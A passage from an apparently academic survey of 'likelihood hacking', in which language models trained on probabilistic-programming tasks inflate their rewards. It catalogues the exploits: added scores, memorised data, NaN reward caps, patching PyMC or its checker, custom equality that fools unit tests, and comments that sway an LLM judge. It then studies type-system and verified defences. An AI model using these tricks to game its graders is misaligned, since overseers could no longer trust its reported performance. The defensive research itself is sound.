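| No branching on unobserved data | Probability of heads 0.9 if the flip is heads, 0.1 if it is tails | 1.8 | Conditionals: the branch weights depend on the flip that the branches observe |
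| Same data in both branches | Toss another fair coin, then either observe the flip or ignore it | 1.5 | Conditionals: the branch that ignores the flip has M = 2 |

The program with added densities raises its reward without using `score` or the data. Each unused draw doubles the weight of every run, so ten of them add 6.93 to the reward.

A program that observes each datum once can still fail to be a genuine model if it can read the data first. Suppose a program observes each of two flips once, predicting each from the other with probability 0.9 that they match. The two matching outcomes have weight 0.81 each and the other two 0.01 each, so the weights sum to M = 1.64. Statisticians use products like this, called pseudo-likelihoods, when the true likelihood is too hard to compute. In the safe language, the program has to observe one flip first without using the other.

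Banning `score` alone would also achieve little, because a program can get the same effect by observing a constant. Since there are several ways to do this, and many different accounts of the data lead to the same weights, *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* concludes that nobody can recover the intended inference problem from the text of an ordinary probabilistic program. The data context removes much of this ambiguity by naming the quantities that the program observes. Each type also has one fixed base measure, so a program cannot treat the same datum as a continuous measurement in one branch and a coin flip in another.

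The restrictions are sufficient but not necessary. A program that calls `score(1)` and then `score(-1)` has M = 1, yet the checker rejects it. Modellers can often get the same effect another way. The earlier PyMC program, which added log(1/m) to favour small upper limits, could instead draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and set m = 100^u. This gives the same prior without a score, and M is 1 instead of 0.047.

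### The best average score belongs to the best model

The theorem matters for training because it removes the log M term from the earlier formula for the average reward. For a well-typed program with density q, and held-out data with density h, what remains is

average reward = ∫ h log h dy − KL(h‖q),

provided that ∫ h |log h| dy is finite. The divergence is never negative, so no program can score higher on average than the true distribution. If none of the available programs matches it exactly, the highest average goes to the one with the smallest divergence.

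In the earlier example of three fair flips, a model that gave heads a probability of 0.9 overtook the correct one by adding `score(2)`. In the safe language, it can raise its average only by moving its predictions closer to the true probability.

The reward in any one training step can still differ from the average over H. Three flips of the fair coin give three heads one time in eight, and then the wrong model scores −0.32 and the right one −2.08. In their coin-flip runs, Karwowski and colleagues scored all the programs for a prompt on the same three flips, so the wrong model could score higher in a single group even without any hacking, though the right model should score higher on average over many draws.

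The result also doesn't guarantee that the best available program is good. A Gaussian model of data with frequent extreme values is well typed and has M = 1, but it will badly underestimate the chance of an extreme value. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) examined probabilistic programs that language models wrote from neutral descriptions. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically misspecified, and unit tests caught none of them. When fifteen language models tried to repair faulty programs, feedback from unit tests was worse than no feedback, because a passing test made further repairs less likely. Feedback on calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) worked much better, and raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 33% without feedback to 92%.

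### Memorising data with a genuine model

The argument about averages requires held-out data, and the type system cannot supply them. Suppose a language model has seen that y = 1.37 and writes

```
observe(y, gauss(1.37, 0.001))
```

The program is well typed, and M is 1 because its high density near 1.37 is offset by lower density everywhere else. The reward is 5.99 if the scorer uses the same datum, but −44 if it uses a fresh measurement of 1.38.

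A more cautious program can memorise a datum at little risk. If the true distribution is a standard Gaussian, it can write

```
observe(y, mix(0; gauss(1.37, 0.001), gauss(0, 1)))
```

which gives each component a weight of one half. On fresh data this usually loses log 2 ≈ 0.69 compared with the correct model. But when the scorer reuses 1.37, the program scores 5.30 and the correct model −1.86. Memorising therefore pays if the old datum makes up more than about 9% of the scorer's draws.

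Even when the held-out data is kept out of the prompt, training can fit it if the scorer uses one fixed set throughout, because the rewards carry information about that set. The game in the theorem avoids this by drawing new data. In the coin-flip experiment, the reward was the likelihood of the training flips, but each prompt at each step got new flips.

A program can also earn an infinite reward without memorising anything. Take

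```
let s ← sample(gauss(0, 1)) in
observe(y, gauss(0, s))
```

When s is positive but small, the density at y = 0 is about 0.4/s. The average of 1/s over such draws is infinite, so Z(0) is infinite too. Z is finite away from zero, and is only 1.32 even at y = 0.001. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that safe programs can have an infinite Z for particular data, but consider this harmless because such data have probability zero. But rounding can make such data common, as with the astronomer's readings, and this program would then score higher than every honest model.

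A designer can prevent this by treating rounded readings as discrete data, so the program must assign a probability to each possible reading. The reward then cannot exceed 0, although a program could still score close to 0 on data it had memorised.

### Features the language leaves out

The proof covers a small language without recursion, higher-order functions (functions that take or return other functions) or a command for normalising part of a program. Adding any of these would raise new questions about data use. With recursion, a program could loop forever half the time and lose half its weight, giving M = 0.5. This would lower its reward, so it is unlikely to be exploited, but the theorem as stated would no longer hold. Karwowski and colleagues instead caution that, with recursion, a checker might be unable to decide whether a program uses its data correctly.

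Higher-order functions would let a program wrap an observation in a function and call that function twice, so the checker would have to track the data inside each function. The language also computes with exact real numbers instead of the rounded ones computers use, and its scorer returns the exact value of an integral.

### Other ways to constrain probabilistic programs

Earlier type systems for probabilistic programs mostly had other aims. *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (Gorinova, Gordon and Sutton, 2018) formalises the core of Stan and presents a more flexible version of it. The paper treats a Stan program as a deterministic program that computes a log-density at a given point. Its type system tracks how information flows between variables, and a translator uses this to sort the program into Stan's blocks, such as those for preprocessing and inference. *Conditional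 independence by typing* (2020) extends the system to split a program's density into two parts, one for the data and parameters and one for quantities that a random number generator can draw afterwards.

Neither system requires M to be 1, because Gorinova and colleagues divide the program's density by Z to get the posterior. Dividing by Z gives no protection when Z itself is the reward.

*Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021) describes a type system that checks a model against a second program, the *guide*, which proposes values for the model's random variables. If the model allows any positive number and the guide proposes only numbers below 1, an algorithm that relies on the guide will miss part of the answer. The type system prevents this by guaranteeing *absolute continuity*, which means that the two programs give probability zero to the same sets of outcomes. Multiplying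 all of a model's weights by 10,000 leaves those sets unchanged, so absolute continuity does not rule out likelihood hacking. The guarantee could still help an evaluator that lets submissions supply their own guide.

In *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2026), types describe the distribution of a program's results, and every well-formed type gives those results a total probability of 1. For a reward based on likelihood, however, we need the total over possible data. If a program ignores a coin flip in the data, its results have total weight 1 whether the flip is heads or tails, so its data mass, summed over both outcomes, is 2.

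The closest parallel is *probabilistic circuits*, which Peharz (2026) presents in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* as a cross between graphical models and neural networks. A circuit starts from simple distributions over individual variables and combines them by weighted sums and products. It is *decomposable* if the factors of each product involve different variables, and *smooth* if the terms of each sum involve the same variables. If a circuit has both properties, its simple distributions are normalised, and the weights in each sum add up to 1, then an induction like the one above shows that the circuit has total 1.

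Karwowski and colleagues note that their conditions seem analogous to decomposability and smoothness in arithmetic circuits. Decomposability corresponds to the sequencing rule, which gives p₁ and p₂ different data, and smoothness corresponds to the conditional rule, which gives both branches the same data. A lemma in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) makes the comparison more precise. If we keep only one term of every sum in a circuit, each variable still appears exactly once, because smoothness ensures that it appears at least once and decomposability ensures that it appears at most once.

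The sequencing rule is more permissive than a product in a circuit, because p₂ can depend on the result of p₁, including data that p₁ has observed. This makes realistic models easier to write. But one pass through a circuit computes a likelihood exactly, while the likelihood of a safe program can be an integral with no closed form, which the evaluator has to estimate.

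## Checkers for Stan and PyMC programs

The soundness theorem covers a small language that isn't used in practice, so Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that apply its restrictions to Stan and PyMC. *SafeStan* reads the source code of a Stan program and rejects programs that violate the restrictions before they run. *SafePyMC* inspects the model object that a PyMC program has already built in memory, which makes checking harder.

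### Reading a Stan program before it runs

This Stan program is the earlier coin model, with a uniform prior on the bias p:

```
data { int<lower=0, upper=1> flip; }
parameters { real<lower=0, upper=1> p; }
model {
  p ~ uniform(0, 1);
  flip ~ bernoulli(p);
}
```

In Stan, a line with a tilde adds the log-density of the variable on its left to a running total called `target`, whether that variable is data or a parameter. It does not draw a value. An evaluator finds Z by integrating exp(`target`) over all parameter values within the declared bounds.

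SafeStan is a modified version of Stan's compiler, documented in jkarwowski's *SafeStan (SStan) for stanc3*. The designer gives the compiler a list of *protected* variables, the data that the program must score. Each must appear exactly once on the left of a tilde, under its own name, and the program cannot use it before that line. The distribution on the right must be one of Stan's own. The compiler rejects any direct edit to the total score, such as `target += 2`.

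Stan also needs a rule, unnecessary in the small language, that every parameter must have exactly one prior. In the small language `sample` always draws from a distribution with total 1, but declaring a parameter in Stan only sets the range to integrate over. If the coin program declared an unused parameter q between 0 and 1,000 with no prior, Z would be 1,000 times larger for either flip and the reward 6.9 higher. A second prior can also inflate Z. Giving an unbounded q the prior `normal(0, 0.001)` twice squares its density, and the square integrates to 282 instead of 1.

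Stan's developers already regarded an unused parameter as a likely mistake. The test program in *'Pedantic Mode' is ready for your testing and feedback*, a thread on the Stan forum, contains an unused parameter, and the compiler warns that it "does not participate in the model". A warning is enough for a modeller who will read it, but nobody reads warnings in a training loop, so SafeStan refuses to compile the program.

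The checker counts how often a scoring line appears in the text, which can differ from how often it runs. So it bans scoring inside loops, where a single line could score the same flip ten times. When a program scores something inside an `if`, both branches must have the same effects on protected data and parameters.

Banning commands by name works only if the list of names is complete. The list by jkarwowski bans only `target +=`, the function that reads the total, and a class of user-written functions that can change it. Karwowski and colleagues used a fuller list when they surveyed public models. It adds `jacobian +=`, which also edits the total, and two commands that stop a computation. It also restricts tilde lines to scoring protected data or parameters. Without that rule, a program could observe the constant 0 from a narrow Gaussian, which raised the data mass to 399 in an earlier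 example.

Even the fuller list lets through some programs whose data mass is not 1. Modellers often declare a standard deviation as positive and give it a `normal(0, 1)` prior. This satisfies every rule, but half of the Gaussian lies below zero, outside the declared bounds, so M = 0.5. Bounds of this kind can only remove prior mass, which lowers the program's reward, so a model would gain nothing by using them this way. But the example shows that the theorem does not automatically apply to Stan. SafeStan also only accepts or rejects programs and does not yet produce a trusted log-likelihood, so the evaluator still has to get that number from Stan.

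### Inspecting a PyMC model

SafePyMC lets the submitted Python code run and then examines the model object the code returns. It rejects the model if it contains a `Potential` term, uses a custom log-density, or fails to attach its observations to the supplied data. This check requires no sampling, so it takes little compute.

By that point, however, the submitted code has already had access to the data, and the object may not show everything the code did. Suppose a program uses a Python `if` to make heads likely when the recorded flip is heads and unlikely when it is tails, as in the earlier trick. For any particular flip, the finished object is an ordinary coin model with a fixed probability and breaks none of the three rules. In Stan, the same trick must read the protected flip before scoring it, which SafeStan forbids. The generated program that copied the flips into the coin's bias also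 seems to satisfy SafePyMC's rules as stated, since it adds no score and observes the right data.

A more basic problem is that Python code can alter the library it uses while it runs. A submission could replace PyMC's function for the log-density of a coin flip with one that adds 10, and the model object would still appear to contain an ordinary coin flip. It could also replace SafePyMC's checking function with one that accepts everything. A designer can block each trick after seeing it, but blocking all of them would require a general method for predicting what Python code will do, which Rice's theorem rules out. Karwowski and colleagues therefore say that SafePyMC cannot be made complete, meaning that it cannot be guaranteed to catch every hack. For an evaluator, this is a failure of soundness. A Stan program has no commands for altering Stan's compiler or library, so each line keeps its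 standard meaning and a checker can work from the program's text.

### Tests on known hacks

The first test of SafePyMC used one honest coin model and 20 exploits from among the highest-scoring programs in training. It rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the honest model. Every program with a reward above 3 in the two long coin-flip runs contained an added score, so the test mostly confirms that the ban on `Potential` catches programs that use it.

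Karwowski and colleagues then ran SafePyMC on 37,339 valid programs from all their training runs. It rejected all 116 that had earned a positive reward, including the 22 for which their numerical recheck was inconclusive. SafePyMC would have accepted a standard honest model with a lucky likelihood estimate, so each of those 22 must contain something it bans, though perhaps in a harmless form.

The 116 programs are only 0.3% of the total, so we can't infer from the result how many hacks with lower rewards got past the checker, or how many honest programs it rejected. One accepted coin model is very little evidence about the latter.

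### Checking programs during training

Stored programs cannot show how a model will respond once a checker affects its reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore also put checkers, which they call gates, into the training loop. One gate translated each PyMC program into Stan and looked for forbidden constructs. In a separate run, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged each program as honest or hacking, and each hacking verdict carried a 100-point penalty. Both runs lasted 12 steps.

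The Stan gate penalised 8 of 4,800 programs, 5 of them only because a comment contained a forbidden word. A comment doesn't change what a program means, so these penalties violate the condition that reward should depend only on meaning. The researchers had not switched on the full SafeStan compiler check, which works on the parsed program. A program that failed translation would also have kept its reward, so over a longer run a model could have learned to write its hacks using PyMC features that the translator doesn't support.

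The judge flagged 5 of 9,203 programs as hacking. The exhaustive check over all eight data sets had missed one of them, because its added score was about 0.049 and the check allows a margin of 0.05. The judge found the added term by reading the code, which involves no numerical margin. But a judge offers no guarantee for programs it has not seen, and it might be swayed by a reassuring comment, such as the one in the regression hack that described the added score as an optional prior.

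Wrong verdicts also affect the honest programs in the same group. In a group of 160 programs with similar rewards, a single reward of −100 raises the standard deviation to about 8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the differences among the other 159 programs nearly disappear for that step.

The exhaustive check flagged 11 of 961 programs in runs without a gate and none of 638 in three runs with one. If the true rate were 1.1% throughout, the chance of finding none in 638 would be less than one in a thousand. However, 420 of those programs came from training with the judge, and only 218 came from training with the Stan gate. At a rate of 1.1%, a sample of 218 would contain no hacks about 8% of the time.

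It is also doubtful that the gates caused the difference, since they penalised too few programs to teach the model much. In the two long runs without a gate, 0.3% of valid programs earned a positive reward. At that rate, the 9,203 programs the judge checked would have included about 28 such programs, but it flagged only 5. Either hacks were rarer in that run for some other reason or the judge missed most of them. The evidence does not support the claim, made in the abstract in the conference proceedings, that SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure", because the full checker was not part of the gated run and hacking had never become common without a gate.

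### What honest modellers lose

Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from public sources to measure how many legitimate models SafeStan would refuse. A language model tried to rewrite each one to fit the rules, and the researchers ran the original and rewritten versions to check that the results matched. Of these models, 315 needed no change and 406 needed minor changes, so 62% were compatible. The share was 88% for the 302 models from the statistician Michael Betancourt's case studies and 53% for all the others.

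The remaining 442 models would need larger changes, for these reasons:

| Main obstacle | Models |
|---|---|
| Flat or other improper priors | 164 |
| Likelihoods that need their own command, such as hidden Markov models | 109 |
| Protected data that would need restructuring | 50 |
| Custom priors or random processes | 43 |
| Hand-coded mixtures | 40 |
| Other | 36 |

A flat prior gives every value of a parameter the same weight over an infinite range, so its total is infinite. Modellers use such priors because the data usually narrow the range enough to give a proper posterior. The marginal likelihood is another matter. If a program observes y from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean μ that has a flat prior, then

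Z(y) = ∫ N(y; μ, 1) dμ = 1

for every y, and M is infinite.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing flat priors with wide proper ones, which software could do automatically. But the reward then depends on the new prior's width. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0, Z(0) is 0.040 if the standard deviation is 10 and 0.0004 if it is 1,000. The wider prior lowers the reward by 4.6, although the posterior for μ hardly changes. Someone has to choose the width, which a modeller who wanted a flat prior was probably trying to avoid.

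Flat priors are less of a problem in the Stan regression run, because its reward compares log Z with and without a test point. If the training data give a proper posterior, the predictive distribution for the test point has total probability 1 even with a flat prior, but SafeStan still rejects the program.

Hand-coded mixtures are often genuine models. Stan has no command for a finite mixture, so modellers compute the logarithm of the weighted sum and add it with `target +=`. To accept this, a checker would have to prove that the added expression is the logarithm of a density with total 1. It is easier to supply a mixture command whose weights always add up to 1, as the small language does. Karwowski and colleagues project that with that command and proper priors, another 204 models would fit, for a total of 79.5%.

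Some of the models counted as compatible might not be usable in training. The instructions for the translating model include an example program that computes the mean of the protected data before scoring them. The suggested "minor" change adds an unprotected copy of the data and computes the mean from that. Nothing in the example uses the mean, so the likelihood stays the same, but a reward-hacking program with access to such a copy could centre a narrow Gaussian on it and then score the protected data exactly once, as the rules require. An evaluator used for training should never supply the copy, so any model that needs one is not really compatible.

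The strongest argument for free scoring is the 109 models that need their own likelihood command. They include capture–recapture studies, which estimate animal populations from repeated sightings, and survival studies in which some patients outlive the study. Stan does not allow discrete parameters, so modellers often have to sum over hidden states by hand and add the result to `target`. Karwowski and colleagues also accept that one measurement can legitimately enter two parts of a hierarchical model. A modeller who wants a good posterior gains nothing by inflating Z.

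The argument for the ban is that, under adversarial optimisation, any relaxation can become a way to attack the reward. This applies to programs written by a model in training, which a designer can restrict without changing ordinary Stan. The remaining drawback is that SafeStan rejects some valid models. If the data come from a hidden Markov process, SafeStan may reject the best model, and training will then favour a worse one. Designers could add commands for such likelihoods one at a time, with a proof for each that its total is 1, but every new command adds code to the trusted base.

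## From the mathematical meaning to the number the machine returns

The soundness theorem for the safe language is about the exact value of Z, which evaluators can rarely compute. In practice, a compiler turns the submitted program into a function that returns a log-density for any parameter values, and an estimator calls this function many times and combines the results. Both the function and the estimator use floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and range. An error in compilation, estimation or arithmetic can give an unearned reward to a program whose data mass is exactly 1.

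### Compiling the density

In the Stan version of the coin program, the bias p must lie between 0 and 1. Sampling algorithms work more easily with parameters that can take any real value, so the compiler replaces p with expit(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x can be any real number. This change of variable requires a correction factor, the *Jacobian*, which is p(1 − p) here. With the factor included, Z after a head is

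∫ expit(x) · expit(x)(1 − expit(x)) dx = ∫₀¹ p dp = 1/2,

as before. If a compiler left it out, the integrand would approach 1 for large x, and Z would be infinite.

Errors in inference software can go unnoticed for a long time because users seldom know the right answer. *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (Tassarotti and Tristan, 2023) mentions a bug in Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 that slightly biased the results of almost every program and that nobody noticed for more than six months.

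By default, Stan drops constants, which doesn't affect sampling but makes a reward incorrect. It translates `y ~ normal(mu, sigma)` into a function that omits the factor 1/√(2π). An honest program that observes values from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 can therefore pass every SafeStan check and still get a reward 0.92 too high for each value, as in the earlier PyMC example that left out the same factor. Stan omits different constants for other distributions, so unless the evaluator switches the default off, a model in training could increase its reward by choosing distributions based on which constants Stan omits.

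Dropping constants can change the posterior. Stan's reference manual claimed that a tilde statement leads to the same sampling behaviour as adding the full log-density to `target`. Tassarotti and Tristan found counterexamples, which Stan's developers confirmed. The two can differ when the parameters decide which statements run. Suppose a parameter u is uniform between 0 and 1. If u is below one half, the program uses a tilde statement to observe y from a Gaussian. Otherwise, it adds the full log-density of the same Gaussian. Both branches describe the same model, so observing y should not change the distribution of u. But the tilde statement drops the Gaussian's constant, so the first branch gets √(2π) ≈ 2.51 times as much weight as the second, and the posterior probability that u is below one half is 2.51/3.51, or 71%.

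### Estimating Z from random draws

Sequential Monte Carlo, which produced the rewards in the coin-flip runs, estimates Z by multiplying the average weights from its stages. Between stages, it resamples the draws in proportion to their weights.

With the earlier draws of a coin's bias (0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9) and two recorded heads, the average weight for the first head is 0.5. Resampling then picks 0.9 nine times as often as 0.1, so the expected average weight for the second head is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.81)/2 = 0.67. The estimate is therefore about 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.335, close to the exact answer, ∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3.

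If the designer fixes the stages in advance, the estimate of Z is *unbiased*, meaning it averages exactly Z over many repetitions. But the reward is a logarithm, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. For example, an estimator that returns 0.5Z or 1.5Z with equal probability averages Z, but its logarithm averages 0.14 less than log Z. If the errors in the logarithm are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the reward is too low by about s²/2 on average.

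Picking the best of many noisy estimates has the opposite effect. The largest of 160 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.7. If 160 equally good programs each have s = 0.5, the highest reward will be too high by about 2.7 × 0.5 − 0.125 ≈ 1.2 on average, which corresponds to a factor of more than 3 in Z.

GRPO learns from all 160 rewards, so this luck does limited harm. The errors are new each time, so a model can't learn to repeat them. They matter more if the designer stores the highest-scoring programs and trains on them again, because the store would fill up with lucky programs. Estimating Z again with new random draws before storing a program would remove this bias, because the second estimate played no part in the selection.

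A program can also influence how its estimate goes wrong. Suppose only one prior draw in 10,000 has any weight, and that weight is w. The exact Z is w/10,000. With 500 draws, about 95% of estimates are zero, and nearly all the others are w/500, which is 20 times too high. Such a program would normally do very badly, because the reward is the log of the estimate and log 0 is minus infinity. But if the evaluator treats a zero as a failed run and leaves it out of the update, only the inflated estimates remain, and each gives a reward that is 3.0 too high.

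In their regression runs, Karwowski and colleagues used a fixed grid of equally spaced slopes instead of random draws. A grid has no noise, but it makes the same error every time, so training can reinforce programs that benefit from the error. Suppose the slopes are 0.1 apart and a program gives the slope the prior `normal(0, 0.001)`. SafeStan accepts this prior because it is a proper distribution. Its density is 399 at zero and practically zero at the next grid point, so the grid computes its total probability as 399 × 0.1 = 39.9 instead of 1, which adds 3.7 to log Z. In the experiment this factor would have cancelled, because the reward was the difference between two values of log Z from the same grid. If the reward were log Z alone, a SafeStan program could exploit the error.

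### Overflow and rounding

The largest number in the standard 64-bit format is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so e^x overflows when x exceeds about 709.8. Any particular sequence of 1,100 fair coin flips has probability 2^(−1100), which rounds to zero even though the format can easily store its natural logarithm, about −762. Evaluators avoid most of these problems by working with logarithms throughout. To average several weights, they subtract the largest logarithm from each one before exponentiating, then add it back to the logarithm of the average.

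Some calculations still fail. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number returns false. In Python, `min(20, x)` therefore returns 20 when x is NaN, while `min(x, 20)` returns NaN. An evaluator that caps rewards with `min(20, x)` would give the maximum reward to any program that made x NaN.

Rounding can also reopen a loophole that exact arithmetic closes. The regression reward is the difference between two values of log Z, so a constant that a program adds once to its score should cancel. If the constant is 10²⁰, however, the log-densities of the data are lost to rounding, because 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 16,384 apart. Both values of log Z then equal 10²⁰, and the reward is exactly 0. This is higher than the true model's reward, which would average about −2.25 because the noise in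 that experiment had a standard deviation of 2.3. SafeStan would reject this program because it edits the score directly.

### A verified compiler for part of Stan

Proofs can remove some of these risks. Tassarotti and Tristan built ProbCompCert, which compiles a subset of Stan to C and then uses CompCert to produce machine code. They used the proof assistant Coq to prove that three of its steps leave the program's posterior unchanged: turning tildes into explicit additions to the log-density, removing the bounds on parameters, and dropping additive constants.

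A reward based on likelihood needs a different theorem, because adding a constant to the score changes Z but not the posterior. One of Tassarotti and Tristan's examples is a regression with ten data points, two Gaussian priors, and the line `target += 3.0` inside the loop over the data. The third step removes 3 from each of the ten iterations and the constant log(1/√(2π)) ≈ −0.92 from each of the twelve Gaussian terms. The theorem still holds even though log Z falls by about 19. The step happens to delete the hack of adding 3, but it also deletes constants that belong in a correct likelihood. The first two steps leave Z unchanged, so a designer who wanted a theorem about Z could omit the third.

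Much of ProbCompCert is still trusted without proof, including the parser, the sampling loop and the code that proposes new parameter values. Tassarotti and Tristan also have not formally connected their proof to CompCert's. They assume that Z exists and is not zero. Otherwise, they treat the program's behaviour as undefined, and their guarantee doesn't apply. Ordinary modellers have little reason to write such programs, but a model in training might have a reason to.

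The proofs also rely on axioms that treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Tassarotti and Tristan acknowledge that these axioms are false and keep them in a separate module so that no other proof uses them by accident. The verification therefore rules out a missing Jacobian but not overflow or rounding errors.

ProbCompCert's lack of support for operations on whole vectors is a bigger obstacle to using such a compiler in training than its speed. SafeStan forbids scoring data inside loops, so a SafeStan program for a list of measurements has to score the whole list in one statement, which ProbCompCert cannot compile. On four of five benchmarks, ProbCompCert's density code took less than 85% as long as Stan's.

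*A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) has a theorem closer to what a reward needs. The compiler takes a small functional program that describes how to generate a random value, and produces a function proved in Isabelle, another proof assistant, to be the density of that value. Tassarotti and Tristan note that the output can contain integrals, which someone still has to approximate numerically.

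### Verified samplers

*Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, 2022) presents Zar, which compiles a probabilistic program into a sampler that uses only fair random bits. To flip a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, the sampler can draw two bits, which have four possible outcomes. It returns heads for two of them and tails for one, and draws two new bits if it gets the fourth.

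The main theorem, proved in Coq, is that if the random bits are uniformly distributed in a precise sense, the share of samples with any given property converges to that property's posterior probability. Zar supports unbounded loops, but it is limited to hard conditioning and discrete distributions with rational probabilities.

This theorem also concerns the posterior. A designer can estimate Z with Zar by removing the program's final observation and measuring the fraction of samples that would have satisfied it. For three fair coin flips, one sample in eight matches the recorded data on average, and 100,000 samples would typically give Z to within about 1%. But the theorem guarantees only convergence in the limit. It does not bound the error for a finite number of samples, the running time, or the number of random bits.

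The trusted base includes Coq's type checker, the OCaml compiler, the translation from Coq to OCaml, and the short program that runs the sampler. Bagnall and colleagues must also assume that OCaml's ordinary random number generator supplies bits that are uniform in the required sense.

### The theory in proof assistants

Several groups have formalised the mathematics that defines Z. Affeldt, Cohen and Saito formalised s-finite kernels in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs using S-Finite Kernels in Coq* (2023). *Experimenting with an Intrinsically-Typed Probabilistic Programming Language in Coq* (2023) describes a small language with sampling, scoring and normalisation, in which users can already reason about simple programs. An Isabelle counterpart, *S-Finite Measure Monad on Quasi-Borel Spaces* (2023), also covers higher-order functions, which the safe language leaves out. *Markov kernels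 in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) presents kernels for Lean that are intended for general probability theory.

Karwowski and colleagues proved their soundness theorem on paper. These libraries should make it much easier to check that proof by machine. Readers would then have to trust only the proof assistant and the definitions. But a machine-checked proof would not verify the code that computes Z in a training run.

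### Variational inference

*Variational inference* turns the calculation of a posterior into an optimisation problem. A guide program supplies a distribution q that should resemble the posterior. If w is the weight of a run, then the average of log(w/q) over draws from q is at most log Z. After one head in the coin program, w = p. A uniform guide has q = 1, so the average is

∫₀¹ log p dp = −1,

compared with log Z ≈ −0.69. As the guide approaches the true posterior, 2p, the gap shrinks to zero.

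A reward that is never too high errs in the safer direction, but this requires the guide's density to total 1. A submission that supplies its own guide and reports half the guide's true density raises its reward by log 2. If a guide sometimes proposes values the model rules out, the average reward is minus infinity. Improving a guide by following gradients also requires enough smoothness for those gradients to be meaningful.

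*Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu, Rival and Yang, 2020) covers verifying such conditions. Lee, Rival and Yang continued this work in *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (2022). Even when every condition has been verified, the program usually estimates the average from random draws, so an individual reward can still be too high.

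### Guaranteed bounds on Z

An evaluator can avoid random error altogether by computing two numbers that are certain to enclose Z. After one head, the weight in the coin program is p. If we split the range of p into two halves, the weight is between 0 and 0.5 in the lower half and between 0.5 and 1 in the upper half. Therefore

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 ≤ Z ≤ 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

With a hundred equal pieces, the bounds narrow to 0.495 and 0.505. An evaluator that gives the logarithm of the lower bound as the reward never overstates the likelihood if it always rounds lower bounds down.

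Such bounds can prove that a program is hacking. With `score(2)` added to the coin program, two pieces give a lower bound on Z of 0.25 × 7.39 ≈ 1.85, but a genuine model of a coin flip cannot have Z above 1. Proving that a program is not hacking is harder. A hundred pieces for heads and a hundred for tails show only that M is between 0.99 and 1.01, whereas the type checker establishes that M is exactly 1 without computing any weights.

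*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) extends this method to recursive programs, which can make any number of random draws. Its tool, GuBPI, runs a program on intervals instead of single numbers and tracks the possible range of both the result and the weight. The paper proves that the bounds always enclose the true values, and that under mild conditions finer intervals can make them as tight as desired.

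One example is a lost pedestrian who starts up to 3 km from home and walks random distances of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching home. A step counter shows a total of 1.1 km, with some measurement error. Two standard algorithms, importance sampling in the language Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Pyro, gave clearly different posteriors for the starting point. GuBPI's bounds ruled out Pyro's answer and were consistent with Anglican's.

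The computation required grows quickly with the number of random draws. Splitting each of ten parameters into 100 pieces produces 10²⁰ boxes. Beutner and colleagues acknowledge that GuBPI generally performs poorly in high dimensions, and see testing other inference software as one of its best uses. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) instead bounds Z by bounding the expected weight for each possible starting state of a program, then integrating those bounds over the starting states.

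Using the lower bound as the reward would also favour programs that are easy to bound. A good model with loose bounds could score lower than a worse one with tight bounds, so the evaluator would gain soundness but lose some completeness.

Certified inference does not appear to have been used as a training reward so far. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025), a paper on compiling cryptographic code, describes two verified compilers for probabilistic languages among its related work, ProbCompCert and Zar, and neither has a theorem about Z. Bagnall and colleagues used a verified sampler while training a classifier of handwritten digits, but only as a source of random numbers.

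The three-flip task would be practical for trying certified rewards. The standard honest model has one parameter, so dividing its range into 100 pieces for each of the eight possible data sets takes only 800 interval calculations. A model can also write longer programs with several random variables for this task, and those would need many more calculations.

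## Test suites that run the submission they are grading

Language models write most of their training code in general-purpose languages such as Python, and unit tests usually grade it. The simplest graders load the submission into their own process, call the requested function and compare the results with the expected answers. All code in a Python process shares the same memory, so the submission can alter the objects that compute the verdict. Programs in the safe probabilistic language can't do this because they can only sample, observe, branch and return.

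### Non-interference

The earlier task was to return the absolute value of a whole number, with tests on 3, 0, −2 and −7. Even if nobody changes the test files, a submission can pass with wrong answers when the grader checks whether `result == expected`, because Python lets a programmer define a new kind of number and decide what `==` means for it. A submission that returns an ordinary 0 for every input passes only the test on 0, so its reward is 1/4. If it instead returns a new kind of zero that counts as equal to everything, it passes all four tests and its reward is 1.

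Both submissions compute the same wrong function, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the second one's influence over the comparison. The missing property is *non-interference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described in 1982 for computers that handle secrets. They required that changing the secret inputs never change what a user without clearance sees. The same idea protects integrity if we require that changing untrusted inputs never change trusted outputs.

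A grader cannot satisfy this completely, because the reward has to depend on the submission somehow. We therefore permit one channel, the values that the submission computes on the test inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For any two submissions p and q, we require that

if ⟦p⟧(xᵢ) = ⟦q⟧(xᵢ) for every i, then R(p) = R(q).

A grader that meets this requirement also meets the earlier condition that reward depends only on meaning.

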